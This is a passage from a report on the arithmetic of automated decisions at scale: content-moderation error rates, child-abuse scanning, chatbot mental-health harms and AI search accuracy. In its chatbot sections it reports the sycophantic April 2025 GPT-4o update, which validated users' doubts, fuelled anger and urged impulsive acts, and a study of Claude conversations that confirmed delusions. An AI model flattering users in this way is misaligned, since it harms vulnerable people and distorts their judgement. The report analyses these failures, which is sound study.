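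Reported prevalence also depends on who labels the sample. In the last quarter of 2025, the reported prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent increase to better training for the reviewers who label the samples. The fall in nudity on Facebook, from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% by the second quarter of 2026, is probably real. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) credits it to large language models that found posts the company's older systems had missed.

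### How many posts does Meta wrongly remove?

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would remove less content and try to make fewer mistakes. It had been removing millions of items a day in December 2024, and estimated that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes, a figure repeated in Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). If it was removing three million items a day, 300,000 to 600,000 of those removals may have been mistakes, not counting its action against large spam attacks. Meta then began to wait for a user's report before acting on less serious violations. By the middle of the year, it had cut weekly mistakes in the United States by more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

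Meta's first worldwide figures, in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), put the precision of its removals at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta also reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. This percentage is much smaller because it divides the same mistakes by hundreds of billions of posts instead of by the number of removals.

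Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* that, by Meta's count, it wrongly removed more than 36.5 million items on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or about 570,000 a day in total. Meta has not published the number of people affected, which is smaller because one person may lose several posts.

To estimate precision, Meta has people relabel a sample of removed posts. Meta's *Precision* (2025) acknowledges that these people sometimes make mistakes and that the sample covers most but not all enforcement actions. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that the company estimates precision separately for each type of violation before adding up the mistakes. An overall average can hide a high error rate in one category. Suppose a platform removes 300 million items as spam with 95% precision, and 10 million as incitement to violence with 60% precision.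 Its overall precision is 94%. Applying that average to the incitement removals would give about 600,000 mistakes instead of the actual 4 million. Most of those 4 million mistakes would affect people who post about wars and protests.

By the end of June 2026, about 91% of Meta's removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct. On Instagram, the share of wrong removals had fallen from as much as 13% to about 8% in nine months. But a bug in late 2025 more than doubled the number of wrong removals for what Meta calls "a very brief period".

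### What the Digital Services Act has revealed

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. Companies first chose their own formats, so the Commission introduced a common template in July 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first reports that used it, which cover the second half of 2025. The next table lists the platforms' reported precision and recall (the share of violating content that the system catches) alongside the number of actions they took on their own initiative to enforce their terms. The last column shows how many of those actions would be wrong at the reported precision.

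| Platform | Precision | Recall | Actions in the EU | Implied wrong actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 97.6% | 93.8% | 258.7 million | 6.2 million |
| Pinterest | 96% | 93% | 184.3 million | 7.4 million |
| Facebook | 96% | 52% | 171.8 million | 6.9 million |
| Instagram | 97% | 73% | 55.9 million | 1.7 million |
| YouTube (without ads) | 86.4% | 0.15% | 30.0 million | 4.1 million |
| X | 99.8% | 98.7% | 20.9 million | 0.04 million |
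| Snapchat | 94% | 95% | 19.8 million | 1.2 million |
| LinkedIn | 98% | 87% | 4.0 million | 0.1 million |

The implied total is about 27.5 million wrong actions in six months. This assumes that the precision of the automated systems applies to every action, including those that people took, and that each company measured it honestly and in a similar way. The total also mixes posts, comments and accounts. Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed about 112 million pieces of content in the same six months, 93.8% of them automatically. At 97.6% precision, about 2.5 million of those automated removals were wrong. That is well under half of TikTok's number in the table, but only because this calculation counts fewer actions.

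Even the number of actions is uncertain. Platforms must also send a record of each decision to a public EU database, and these records should match the totals the platforms report. LinkedIn reported 4.01 million of these actions, but its database records showed only 0.15 million.

Because most posts break no rules, Facebook could report an accuracy that rounded to 100.00% even though its systems caught only about half of the violating content. If YouTube's accuracy of 98.92% and its other two figures describe the same set of posts, about 10,800 in every million broke the rules, and the automated system caught 16 of them. A system that removed nothing would have had the same accuracy to two decimal places. YouTube may have calculated recall, the share of violating content caught, in an unusual way, since it reported a recall of 99.96% for advertisements.

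### Why successful appeals undercount the mistakes

In its first report under the Act, TikTok (2023) treated the outcomes of users' appeals as the relevant measure of how well its automated moderation worked. Appeals reveal only some mistakes. If a platform wrongly removes 1,000 posts, one in ten of the affected users appeals, and 60% of those appeals succeed, the platform will record only 60 of the 1,000 mistakes. Many people don't appeal because they don't notice that a post has gone or don't think a comment is worth the trouble. Others give up because they expect the same system to make the same decision.

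EU users appealed 165 million decisions during the Act's first two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. At the pace in the table, eight platforms alone would make 110 million wrong decisions in two years. This rough comparison suggests that platforms leave most of their mistakes uncorrected.

As with Michigan's fraud findings, the people who appeal are not a random sample, so the 30% is not an error rate for all decisions. The same caution applies to figures from the independent bodies that hear disputes after a platform rejects an appeal. In the first half of 2025, these bodies overturned 52% of the Facebook, Instagram and TikTok decisions in the cases they closed. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, ruled against platforms in more than three-quarters of its early decisions, though TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe's First Transparency Report Shines Light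 on Social Media Mistakes* notes that it sometimes did so because the platform had not sent it the content.

### Languages and dialects

Moderation errors are also more common in some languages and dialects than in others. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues trained classifiers on two widely used collections of tweets that people had labelled for offensiveness or abuse. In one collection, the classifier marked 46% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in the English more typical of white Americans.

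The labels were part of the cause. People marked fewer tweets in African American English as offensive when the researchers told them a tweet's likely dialect or its author's likely race. A test that treats the original labels as the truth will therefore count some wrongful flags as correct.

A platform can also make opposite errors in different languages. In 2022 the consultancy BSR reviewed, at Meta's request, how the company had moderated posts during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. BSR found that Meta had removed too much in Arabic, relative to the number of users, and too little in Hebrew. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. It may also have sent some Arabic posts to moderators who did not know the dialect.

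A fixed rule can have the same effect as a poor classifier. Meta used to remove posts that called anyone on its list of dangerous individuals "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr" but with several other meanings. In 2024 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions, said the word accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase. Meta narrowed the rule later that year.

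Meta now plans to hand much of this work to large language models. In one test, they detected accounts impersonating celebrities better than its existing automated systems and human reviewers did. Language models cope with context better than the classifiers of 2019, but they can still judge the same meaning differently when the dialect changes. In *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (2025), Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos tested three models on toxic and harmless sentences in 60 varieties from ten groups of languages. They produced many of the varieties by rewording the same sentences without changing their meaning. The models' ratings still shifted between dialects, and differed even more from human judges' ratings. The experiment shows that the models are sensitive to dialect, but it doesn't show how many real posts they would get wrong, because the reworded sentences may not match how people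 really write.

Reports required by the Digital Services Act could show whether automated moderation fails in particular languages, because the largest platforms must give their error rates for each of the EU's 24 official languages. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 in the first reports. X covered seven, Pinterest gave no breakdown, and Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country. A figure for Belgium mixes Dutch, French and German, so it can't show whether a classifier fails in one of them. Even a complete report would leave out Arabic and Turkish, which millions of people in the EU speak but which aren't official EU languages. It would also combine all dialects of a language into one set of figures.

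### Scanning for child abuse images

Companies also scan photos and private messages for child sexual abuse material, which makes up a tiny share of what people send. Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified about 26,000 as abuse material, or one in 370,000, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025).

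Most of this scanning uses hash matching. Some hashes, such as MD5, match only identical files, while PhotoDNA still matches a picture after someone has resized or slightly altered it. Both methods check for particular images listed in a database, so a holiday photo of a child on a beach is very unlikely to match. Mistakes can occur when two different pictures have similar hashes, or when somebody has added a harmless picture to the database.

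Hash matching can't find an image that nobody has seen before. Companies use classifiers to find new images and to detect grooming, in which an adult approaches a child for sexual purposes. These classifiers have to judge how old a person looks or what a conversation means, and innocent pictures and messages can resemble criminal ones.

| Company | What it detected | Share of flags or actions found wrong, 2024 | How it counted mistakes |
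|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Known images | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | Human reviewers did not confirm the match |
| Yubo | New images and grooming | 13% (20% in 2023) | Moderators took no action |
| Meta | No breakdown by technology | 0.12% (1,800 of 1.5 million) | Meta restored the item |

The gap between Google and Yubo is consistent with their different technologies, but the companies also have different users. Yubo is a social app popular with teenagers, where grooming is probably more common than in ordinary email, so the same classifier would probably have lower precision on email.

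Meta's figure counts only successful appeals, so it is not comparable with either of the other two. Users appealed about 76,900 of the 1.5 million items, and Meta restored 2.3% of those, or about 1,800. If Meta was wrong just as often about the items nobody appealed, the total would be about 35,000 mistakes. That is probably too high, since people who broke the rules have less reason to appeal, but the true number could be several times the one Meta reported.

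The acceptable error rate for each technology follows from the rule that links precision to the base rate. Suppose 26,000 of Microsoft's 9.6 billion items are illegal, and a scanner that examines them all finds 90% of the illegal ones.

| False positive rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 23,400 | 9.6 million | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 23,400 | 96,000 | 20% |
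| 1 in 10 million | 23,400 | 960 | 96% |

Hash matching can make even fewer mistakes than the last row shows. If 0.54% of Microsoft's 26,000 matches were wrong, as at Google, Microsoft made about 140 mistakes, or one in 70 million items. A classifier that judges new images or conversations is very unlikely to be nearly that accurate. There must have been more than 26,000 illegal items, because Microsoft did not find them all, but even ten times as many would raise precision in the top row to only about 2%.

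Critics of scanning use the same arithmetic. In an open letter in May 2024, several hundred scientists pointed out that people send 140 billion WhatsApp messages a day. If a detector examined one in a hundred of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of those, it would produce 1.4 million false alarms a day. The 0.1% was an assumption. A company could reduce false alarms by choosing a stricter threshold, but the detector would then miss more abuse.

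### What happens after a flag

Companies send most reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US clearing house, which forwards them to the police in each country. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received 205,728 reports in 2024 and found that 99,375 (48%) described nothing criminal under German law. In Ireland, police figures obtained by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties show that 471 of 4,192 reports in 2020 (11%) were false positives and 852 contained confirmed abuse material.

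The German figure of 48% may include pictures that a company correctly reported for breaking its rules or US law but that are legal in Germany, so it does not mean that scanners are wrong half the time. But the police still receive the name and private messages of the person in the picture, so the figure describes the burden on innocent people and investigators better than a company's error rate does.

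Supporters of scanning reply that a wrong flag usually does little harm, while missing a real case can leave a child with an abuser. At Google and Yubo, flagged material goes to human reviewers, who can see within seconds that a picture shows a family at the seaside. The UK's Home Office estimated in 2023 that information from social media companies led to 800 arrests a month and helped police protect up to 1,200 children. In the last quarter of 2025, Meta's platforms sent more than 2.6 million reports to the US centre, of which over 660,000 concerned inappropriate interactions with children, including some in which a child seemed to be in immediate danger. Finding known images also helps people whose abuse ended years ago, because strangers may still be sharing the pictures. Digital Watch's *EU lapse in child safety rules raises concerns* reports that nearly 250 child rights organisations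 have called for a lasting legal basis for such scanning.

This is a strong case for hash matching, where the flags are few and mostly right. The case for grooming detection is harder to judge, because a correct flag may do the most good there but errors are much more common. Reliable figures on outcomes would help, but many EU countries gave the Commission late or incomplete data. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against scanning, argues that the Commission can't link the scanning to convictions. His *Chat control evaluation report* quotes the Commission's conclusion that "available data are insufficient" to judge whether the measure is proportionate. The missing data are a good reason to collect better figures, but they aren't evidence that scanning fails to protect children.

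Human review also has limits, because a reviewer who sees only a picture cannot know why it was taken. In 2022 the *New York Times* described a father in San Francisco who had photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse asked for pictures before a video appointment. Google's software flagged the photos, a human reviewer agreed, and Google closed his account. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account.

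### Wrongly closed accounts

Losing an account is usually worse than losing a post, because the user may also lose customers and years of photos and messages. In July 2025 the BBC reported that Instagram had wrongly accused several people of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation and shut them out of their accounts. They described severe stress and fear of what others would think. Meta restored the accounts after the BBC contacted its press office, and more than 100 other people told the BBC that the company had wrongly banned them. Meta admitted a technical error that had suspended some Facebook groups, but denied a wider problem with accounts.

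Complaints sent to journalists can't show how common wrongful bans are, since some people who complain have broken the rules. Meta's published error figures can't either, because they count wrongly removed content rather than wrongly banned people. Facebook and Instagram share their moderation rules, systems and staff, which makes it easier for someone to lose both accounts through one mistake.

Better information may come from outside the company. Glismann (2026) reports in *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* that Appeals Centre Europe found platforms' decisions wrong in more than 1,700 cases, including account suspensions. The Oversight Board has also begun its first review of how Meta disables accounts. In *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, the European Commission says it made Meta's promises to simplify its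 complaints system legally binding on November 30, 2026. Meta has four months to carry them out.

### The EU's scanning law

EU privacy law normally bars companies from scanning private messages, but a temporary exemption introduced in 2021 let them do so voluntarily. It expired on April 3, 2026, while governments and the European Parliament were arguing over a replacement. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Snapchat said they would keep scanning, according to The Star's *EU warns urgent to patch legal gap on online child sex abuse* (2026). In July the EU restored the exemption until April 3, 2028. From February 1, 2027, companies that use it must publish their numbers of hits and false positives and their error rates, according to Alexandersson's *Chat Control 2* (2026).

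Negotiators are still working on a permanent law, which opponents call Chat Control. They have provisionally left out end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (anoni.net community, 2026) reports that by late November they had not agreed whether companies may look for new images and grooming as well as known images. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Parliament wants companies to scan only specific suspects, with a judge's approval, and that the Commission and national governments oppose this limit.

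Both disputes affect the number of false alarms. Limiting scans to known images would keep the false positive rate very low, and limiting them to suspects would raise the base rate, but either limit would miss abuse that nobody yet suspects. *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026) reports that nearly 600 scientists have signed a new open letter against indiscriminate scanning. The negotiators next meet on December 8, 2026. On December 2, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reported that they had still not settled important points.

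## How does the arithmetic apply to chatbots used by a billion people?

A message scanner makes one decision about each message, and somebody can later check whether it was right. A chatbot's 300-word reply, by contrast, may be correct in most sentences, wrong in one, and missing a warning the reader needed. So testers must decide what counts as a failure before they can calculate an error rate, and experts don't always agree. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies to people in serious distress reached the same verdict only 71–77% of the time.

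The replies also vary from one run to the next. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a *New York Times* story in the Miami Herald, explains that Google's AI may answer a question correctly and then get it wrong seconds later. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a certain question 1% of the time. A tester who asks once has a 99% chance of missing it, but if a million people ask, about 10,000 will get the dangerous answer.

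Harm can also build up over a long conversation. If each reply has an independent 0.1% chance of being harmful, a conversation with 200 replies has an 18% chance of containing at least one harmful reply. Real failures are not independent, because a chatbot bases each reply on what came before. If it has agreed that a man's neighbours are spying on him, it may well agree with his next suspicion. According to THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as conversations lengthen. Sometimes the danger is visible only across separate conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests that look ordinary unless one knows that the user showed signs of distress in an earlier chat. A test that scored each reply alone would miss these cases.

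### Four factors

The expected number of people harmed is still a product, but it has more terms than before:

people harmed = users × share in a risky situation × chance that the model responds badly × chance that a bad response causes harm

Each factor applies only to the people who remain after the previous one. The third factor is the chance that a person in the risky situation gets a bad response, which may be far higher than the chance for everyone else.

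Companies publish the first factor. OpenAI estimated the second in October 2025, when ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users.

| What a user's conversations show | Share of weekly users | Number at 800 million users | Number at 1 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
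| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

The groups overlap, so adding the rows would count some people more than once. The last column assumes that the shares stay the same as the number of users grows. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million in February 2026 but did not update the shares. Neither did the company's May post on context or its *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026), published in August.

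These are shares of users in distress, not error rates. They don't show that ChatGPT caused the distress or responded badly to it. Any service with 800 million weekly users would have many who were thinking about suicide.

The shares are also uncertain, because false positives can outnumber cases this rare. If software found 90% of the 560,000 users with signs of psychosis or mania but wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else, it would count about 1.3 million people. OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change its figures significantly, but it does not give its detector's error rates.

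As with the missed rations, a weekly share also does not show how many different people are affected over a year. For signs of suicidal planning, the total would be 1.2 million if the same people showed them every week, but about 60 million if each week's group were an independent random sample of users.

### The two missing factors

OpenAI has not given the third factor, the chance of a bad response, for real conversations. It estimated only that an update to its GPT-5 model, along with other safeguards, had reduced undesirable responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%. The number of people affected depends on the rate before the reduction. The next table shows results for the 1.2 million people at three possible rates, assuming that each person has one exchange in which the response matters and that one bad response in 100 does harm.

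| Assumed failure rate before the update | Rate after a 65% reduction | People who get a bad response each week | People harmed each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5% | 42,000 | 420 |
| 1% | 0.35% | 4,200 | 42 |
| 0.1% | 0.035% | 420 | 4 |

All three rows are consistent with what OpenAI published. The last column is even less certain than the others, because the one in 100 is invented and nobody has measured the real figure. The real figure would depend partly on what happens after the response. For example, ChatGPT can alert parents who have linked their accounts to a teenager's, but *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that found this protection had failed. Outsiders don't know what share of alerts never go out, according to Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for teens*.

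OpenAI's test score for the updated model cannot fill the gap, because the company chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad responses. It ran the model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, and 91% of the responses met its standard. OpenAI states that the "error rates are not representative of average production traffic". ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reported from this result that ChatGPT fails to direct people to professional help 9% of the time. Multiplying 9% by 1.2 million to get 108,000 failures a week would be wrong because it applies the test's error rate to ordinary use.

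The true rate per response is probably below 9%, because most real conversations are easier. But someone in a crisis may send hundreds of messages, which gives the model many more chances to fail. The score also combines very different kinds of failure, since a response can fall short of the standard without encouraging self-harm.

Hard tests are better suited to comparing two versions of a model, though they can mislead even then. The table compares the fall in failures on OpenAI's tests with the fall it estimates for real conversations.

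| Subject | Test failures, earlier GPT-5 | Test failures, updated GPT-5 | Reduction on the test | Estimated reduction in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 73% | 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% | 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 3% | 94% | 80% |

For two of the three subjects, the test made the improvement look larger than it was in actual use. Some outside evidence supports the improvement itself. According to MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a lab at MIT found that the new model did significantly better in simulated mental health crises, though it still faltered with people who felt addicted to chatbots.

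### The update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days. The update had done well on average, but it made the model much more sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users even when this was bad for them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

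OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their responses and adjusting the models to produce more responses that score well. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

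OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions before launch, generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly named sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company relied on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

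OpenAI began the launch on April 24 and completed it the next day. By Sunday, April 27, it could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If 0.07% of them showed signs of psychosis or mania, the share OpenAI estimated that autumn, that was about 350,000 people each week.

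If the A/B test had included 10,000 people, about seven of them would have shown such signs, assuming the same rate. Even if the new model had been disastrous for all seven, the average rating would hardly have moved. A larger trial would have made the average more precise but still misleading, because a person whose delusion the chatbot confirms may well press thumbs-up.

OpenAI was also likely to miss the harm in live conversations. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that the company was not yet searching them for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. After the episode, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before launch. It also promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B test results looked good. Its account gives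 no estimate of how many people the update harmed.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes closer than any other study to measuring the second and third factors together. The researchers examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They looked for "situational disempowerment", in which a conversation leads people to false beliefs about reality, moral judgements that are not really their own, or actions that conflict with their values. Transcripts rarely show what someone believed or did afterwards, so the researchers mainly rated the potential for each kind of harm.

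The researchers used four levels of severity: none, mild, moderate and severe. For beliefs about reality, a case was mild if the chatbot failed to correct a small factual error, moderate if it validated a questionable belief, and severe if it confirmed a delusion or gave the user fabricated information. One Claude model removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable Claude model rated the rest without the researchers reading them. On a set of conversations that people had also rated, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human rating.

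About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort someone's view of reality. Severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis. The researchers estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe potential for distorting reality and about 300,000 with severely vulnerable users.

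Some users showed signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it. In another 0.018%, they showed signs of having acted against their own values. Some had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers consider these rates lower bounds because many people who regret following a chatbot's advice never return to say so.

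The rates for potential harm could be too low or too high. The first model missed about 10% of the conversations it should have kept, which could make the rates too low. But agreement within one level is a loose standard when severe cases are rare. If the second model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%.

The average also depends on what people talk about. Moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of the total. A chatbot that people use mostly for personal advice could therefore have a much higher average than Claude, even if it responded the same way.

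Among conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than the rest. This supports OpenAI's explanation of its flattering update, and it means a company can't rely on user approval to find this kind of harm. Conversations with this potential also became more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers could not tell whether the model had changed, the users had changed, or users were choosing different conversations to rate.

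### Wrong answers at the top of a search page

Factual errors are easier to score than bad advice. Google places AI Overviews, summaries written by its Gemini model, above many search results. The AI company Oumi tested these summaries for the *New York Times* with SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions with known answers. In February 2026, 91% of the overviews were correct, up from 85% in October 2025.

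The *Times* calculated that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, based on more than 5 trillion searches a year. That figure is right only if most searches produce an AI Overview. *Google AI Overviews* (Chandler, 2026) uses the same error rate but estimates 225 billion wrong answers a year, which implies that half of all searches produce an overview. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that only 13.7% of 55,393 trending searches produced one.

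| Share of searches with an overview | Overviews a year | Wrong answers an hour at a 9% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 trillion | 51 million |
| 50% | 2.5 trillion | 26 million |
| 13.7% | 685 billion | 7 million |

Trending searches are mostly short phrases about sport and entertainment, and Overviews appeared for 65% of the searches phrased as questions, so 13.7% may be too low for searches in general. The 9% may be too high, because SimpleQA's questions are designed to be difficult. Google also objects that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not reflect what people search for. Oumi replies that Gemini models' scores on Google's own corrected version are within about three percentage points of their scores on the original.

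Most of these errors probably do little harm. One overview said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987 instead of 1986. But a reader can't easily tell which answers to distrust, because only 39% of the overviews were both correct and fully supported by the pages they cited.

Xu and colleagues found better support when they divided 7,491 overviews into 98,020 claims. The cited pages contradicted 2.7% of the claims and did not mention another 7.0%. An overview contained about 13 claims on average, so the pages contradicted roughly one claim for every three overviews. Some of these were not real errors; a weather page, for instance, might have changed before the researchers saved it. Health had the highest rate of supported claims, at 95%, but the sample included only 74 health overviews.

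### Health answers

A much larger test of health questions had worse results. In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues entered 3,611 questions from HealthBench into Google (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026). HealthBench is a collection of realistic health conversations for which physicians have listed what a good answer should include and avoid. Google produced an overview for 96% of the questions. The researchers estimate that the cited pages supported 57% of the statements that carried a citation. Longer questions and different checking software partly explain the gap between this and the earlier 95%.

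For 2,065 of the overviews, the physicians' list included a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid. One example was advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. Of these overviews, 22.2% made at least one such claim. Even among the overviews that passed a general check for factual errors, 28% made one of the specific claims.

The 22.2% applies to only some of the test's questions. Across all 3,610, it amounts to about 458 overviews, or 12.7%. At that rate, a million similar questions would produce about 127,000 overviews with a claim that physicians had warned against. Real searches are usually shorter and simpler than HealthBench's questions, which had a median length of 31 words, so the 12.7% can't be multiplied by Google's traffic, just as OpenAI's 9% can't be multiplied by ChatGPT's.

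The overviews did much better in emergencies, referring people to care with appropriate urgency in 94.9% of 413 cases. They failed in about 21 cases, and at that rate they would fail 51,000 times for every million such questions. Missing content accounted for 89% of the points the overviews lost for accuracy. A language model did the grading, but in a separate check it agreed with physicians slightly more than the physicians agreed with one another.

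### Benefits, and the difficulty of assigning blame

None of these studies shows whether people would be better off without the chatbot. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that ordinary websites contain errors too, and that Oumi did not test whether traditional search results would have given better answers. As with driverless cars, a fair comparison would set the chatbot against what people would otherwise have used.

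A person in distress who turns to a chatbot may have no one else to ask. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had used a chatbot for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, about the same share as had received professional counselling. Most of these users had told no one. The findings show how many people a good response could reach, though they do not prove that the advice helped.

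The benefits can be estimated with the same four factors. Suppose a chatbot responds badly to 1% of 1.2 million people at risk, and one in 100 of those bad responses does harm. The chatbot then harms 120 people. If one good response in 100 leads someone to seek help they otherwise wouldn't have, it helps about 11,900. If only one good response in 100,000 does, it helps about 12, and harm is ten times as common as benefit. Even the higher figure would not prove that the chatbot does more good than harm, because a single death may outweigh many useful conversations.

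An individual case rarely establishes whether a chatbot caused the harm. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend, and who later died. Without the chatbot, she might have told one of them, or nobody. Several families have sued OpenAI, and a California court has combined some of the cases. OpenAI asks people to reserve judgement because the first court filings leave out many circumstances. That is reasonable for any one case, but harm is also easy to undercount when its cause is hard to prove.

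An experiment comparing people who use a chatbot with people who do not would have to be enormous. If a serious outcome normally affects one person in 10,000 and a chatbot raises the risk by a fifth, researchers would need about 4.3 million people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. Only the largest chatbot companies have that many users, and they see what people type but usually not what happens to them afterwards.

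## What tests before launch would catch these failures?

Most of the failures described so far would have appeared in tests much smaller than a comparison of millions of users, which few operators could run before launch. The operator would need to set a limit on harm, choose the right subgroups, test enough people in each, report results for each subgroup, try out the whole process and then launch exactly what it had tested. Chatbot operators also need ways to estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in an ordinary test.

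### Set a limit on harm and work back

Before testing, an operator can decide how many people it is prepared to harm and work out the size of the test from that limit. Testers often measure an error rate first and then ask whether it is low enough. Suppose a national agency will accept at most 1,000 wrongful suspensions among 10 million entitled claimants, or 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, it needs about 30,000 tests without a failure to be 95% confident of meeting that limit. If each of 20 subgroups must meet the same rate, it needs about 30,000 tests for each, or 600,000 in total.

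The limit must also cover a set period. If the agency runs its check every month and the mistakes fall on different people each time, a limit of 1,000 a year allows only about 83 mistakes per run. That is a rate of 1 in 120,000, and showing that the system meets it takes 360,000 tests without a failure.

A test that allows no failures will reject many good systems. A longer test that allows a few failures can give the same 95% confidence and reject far fewer of them.

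| True rate of wrongful suspensions | Chance of no failures in 30,000 tests | Chance of five or fewer in 105,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (the limit) | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 22% | 57% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 55% | 98% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 74% | 99.9% |

The difference between the two tests grows with the number of subgroups. A system whose failure rate is a tenth of the limit has only about a 1 in 400 chance of completing 30,000 tests in each of 20 subgroups without a failure. With the longer test, its chance of passing in all 20 is above 98%, but the agency has to run 2.1 million tests in total.

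Running that many tests can be practical for a database check. The agency can run the check on real claims without acting on the results and investigate only the claims it flags, because only a flagged claim can be a false positive. If 0.5% of claims are ineligible and the check catches 90% of them, 2.1 million claims will produce about 9,450 correct flags and, in a good system, very few wrong ones. At 20 minutes a file, two caseworkers could investigate them all in a year.

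Biometric tests cost more because each one needs a different person. If a ration programme with 10 million users paid volunteers $20 each to try a fingerprint reader, 600,000 tests would cost $12 million, or $1.20 per user.

Writing down the error limit forces officials to defend it, although statistics can't determine what it should be. HMRC's child benefit pilot wrongly suspended 1,411 families out of 200,000. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would have allowed 20. At the pilot's rate, a national check would wrongly suspend about 49,000 families, and a minister asked to approve that number in advance might well have refused.

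### Choose subgroups by how the system could fail

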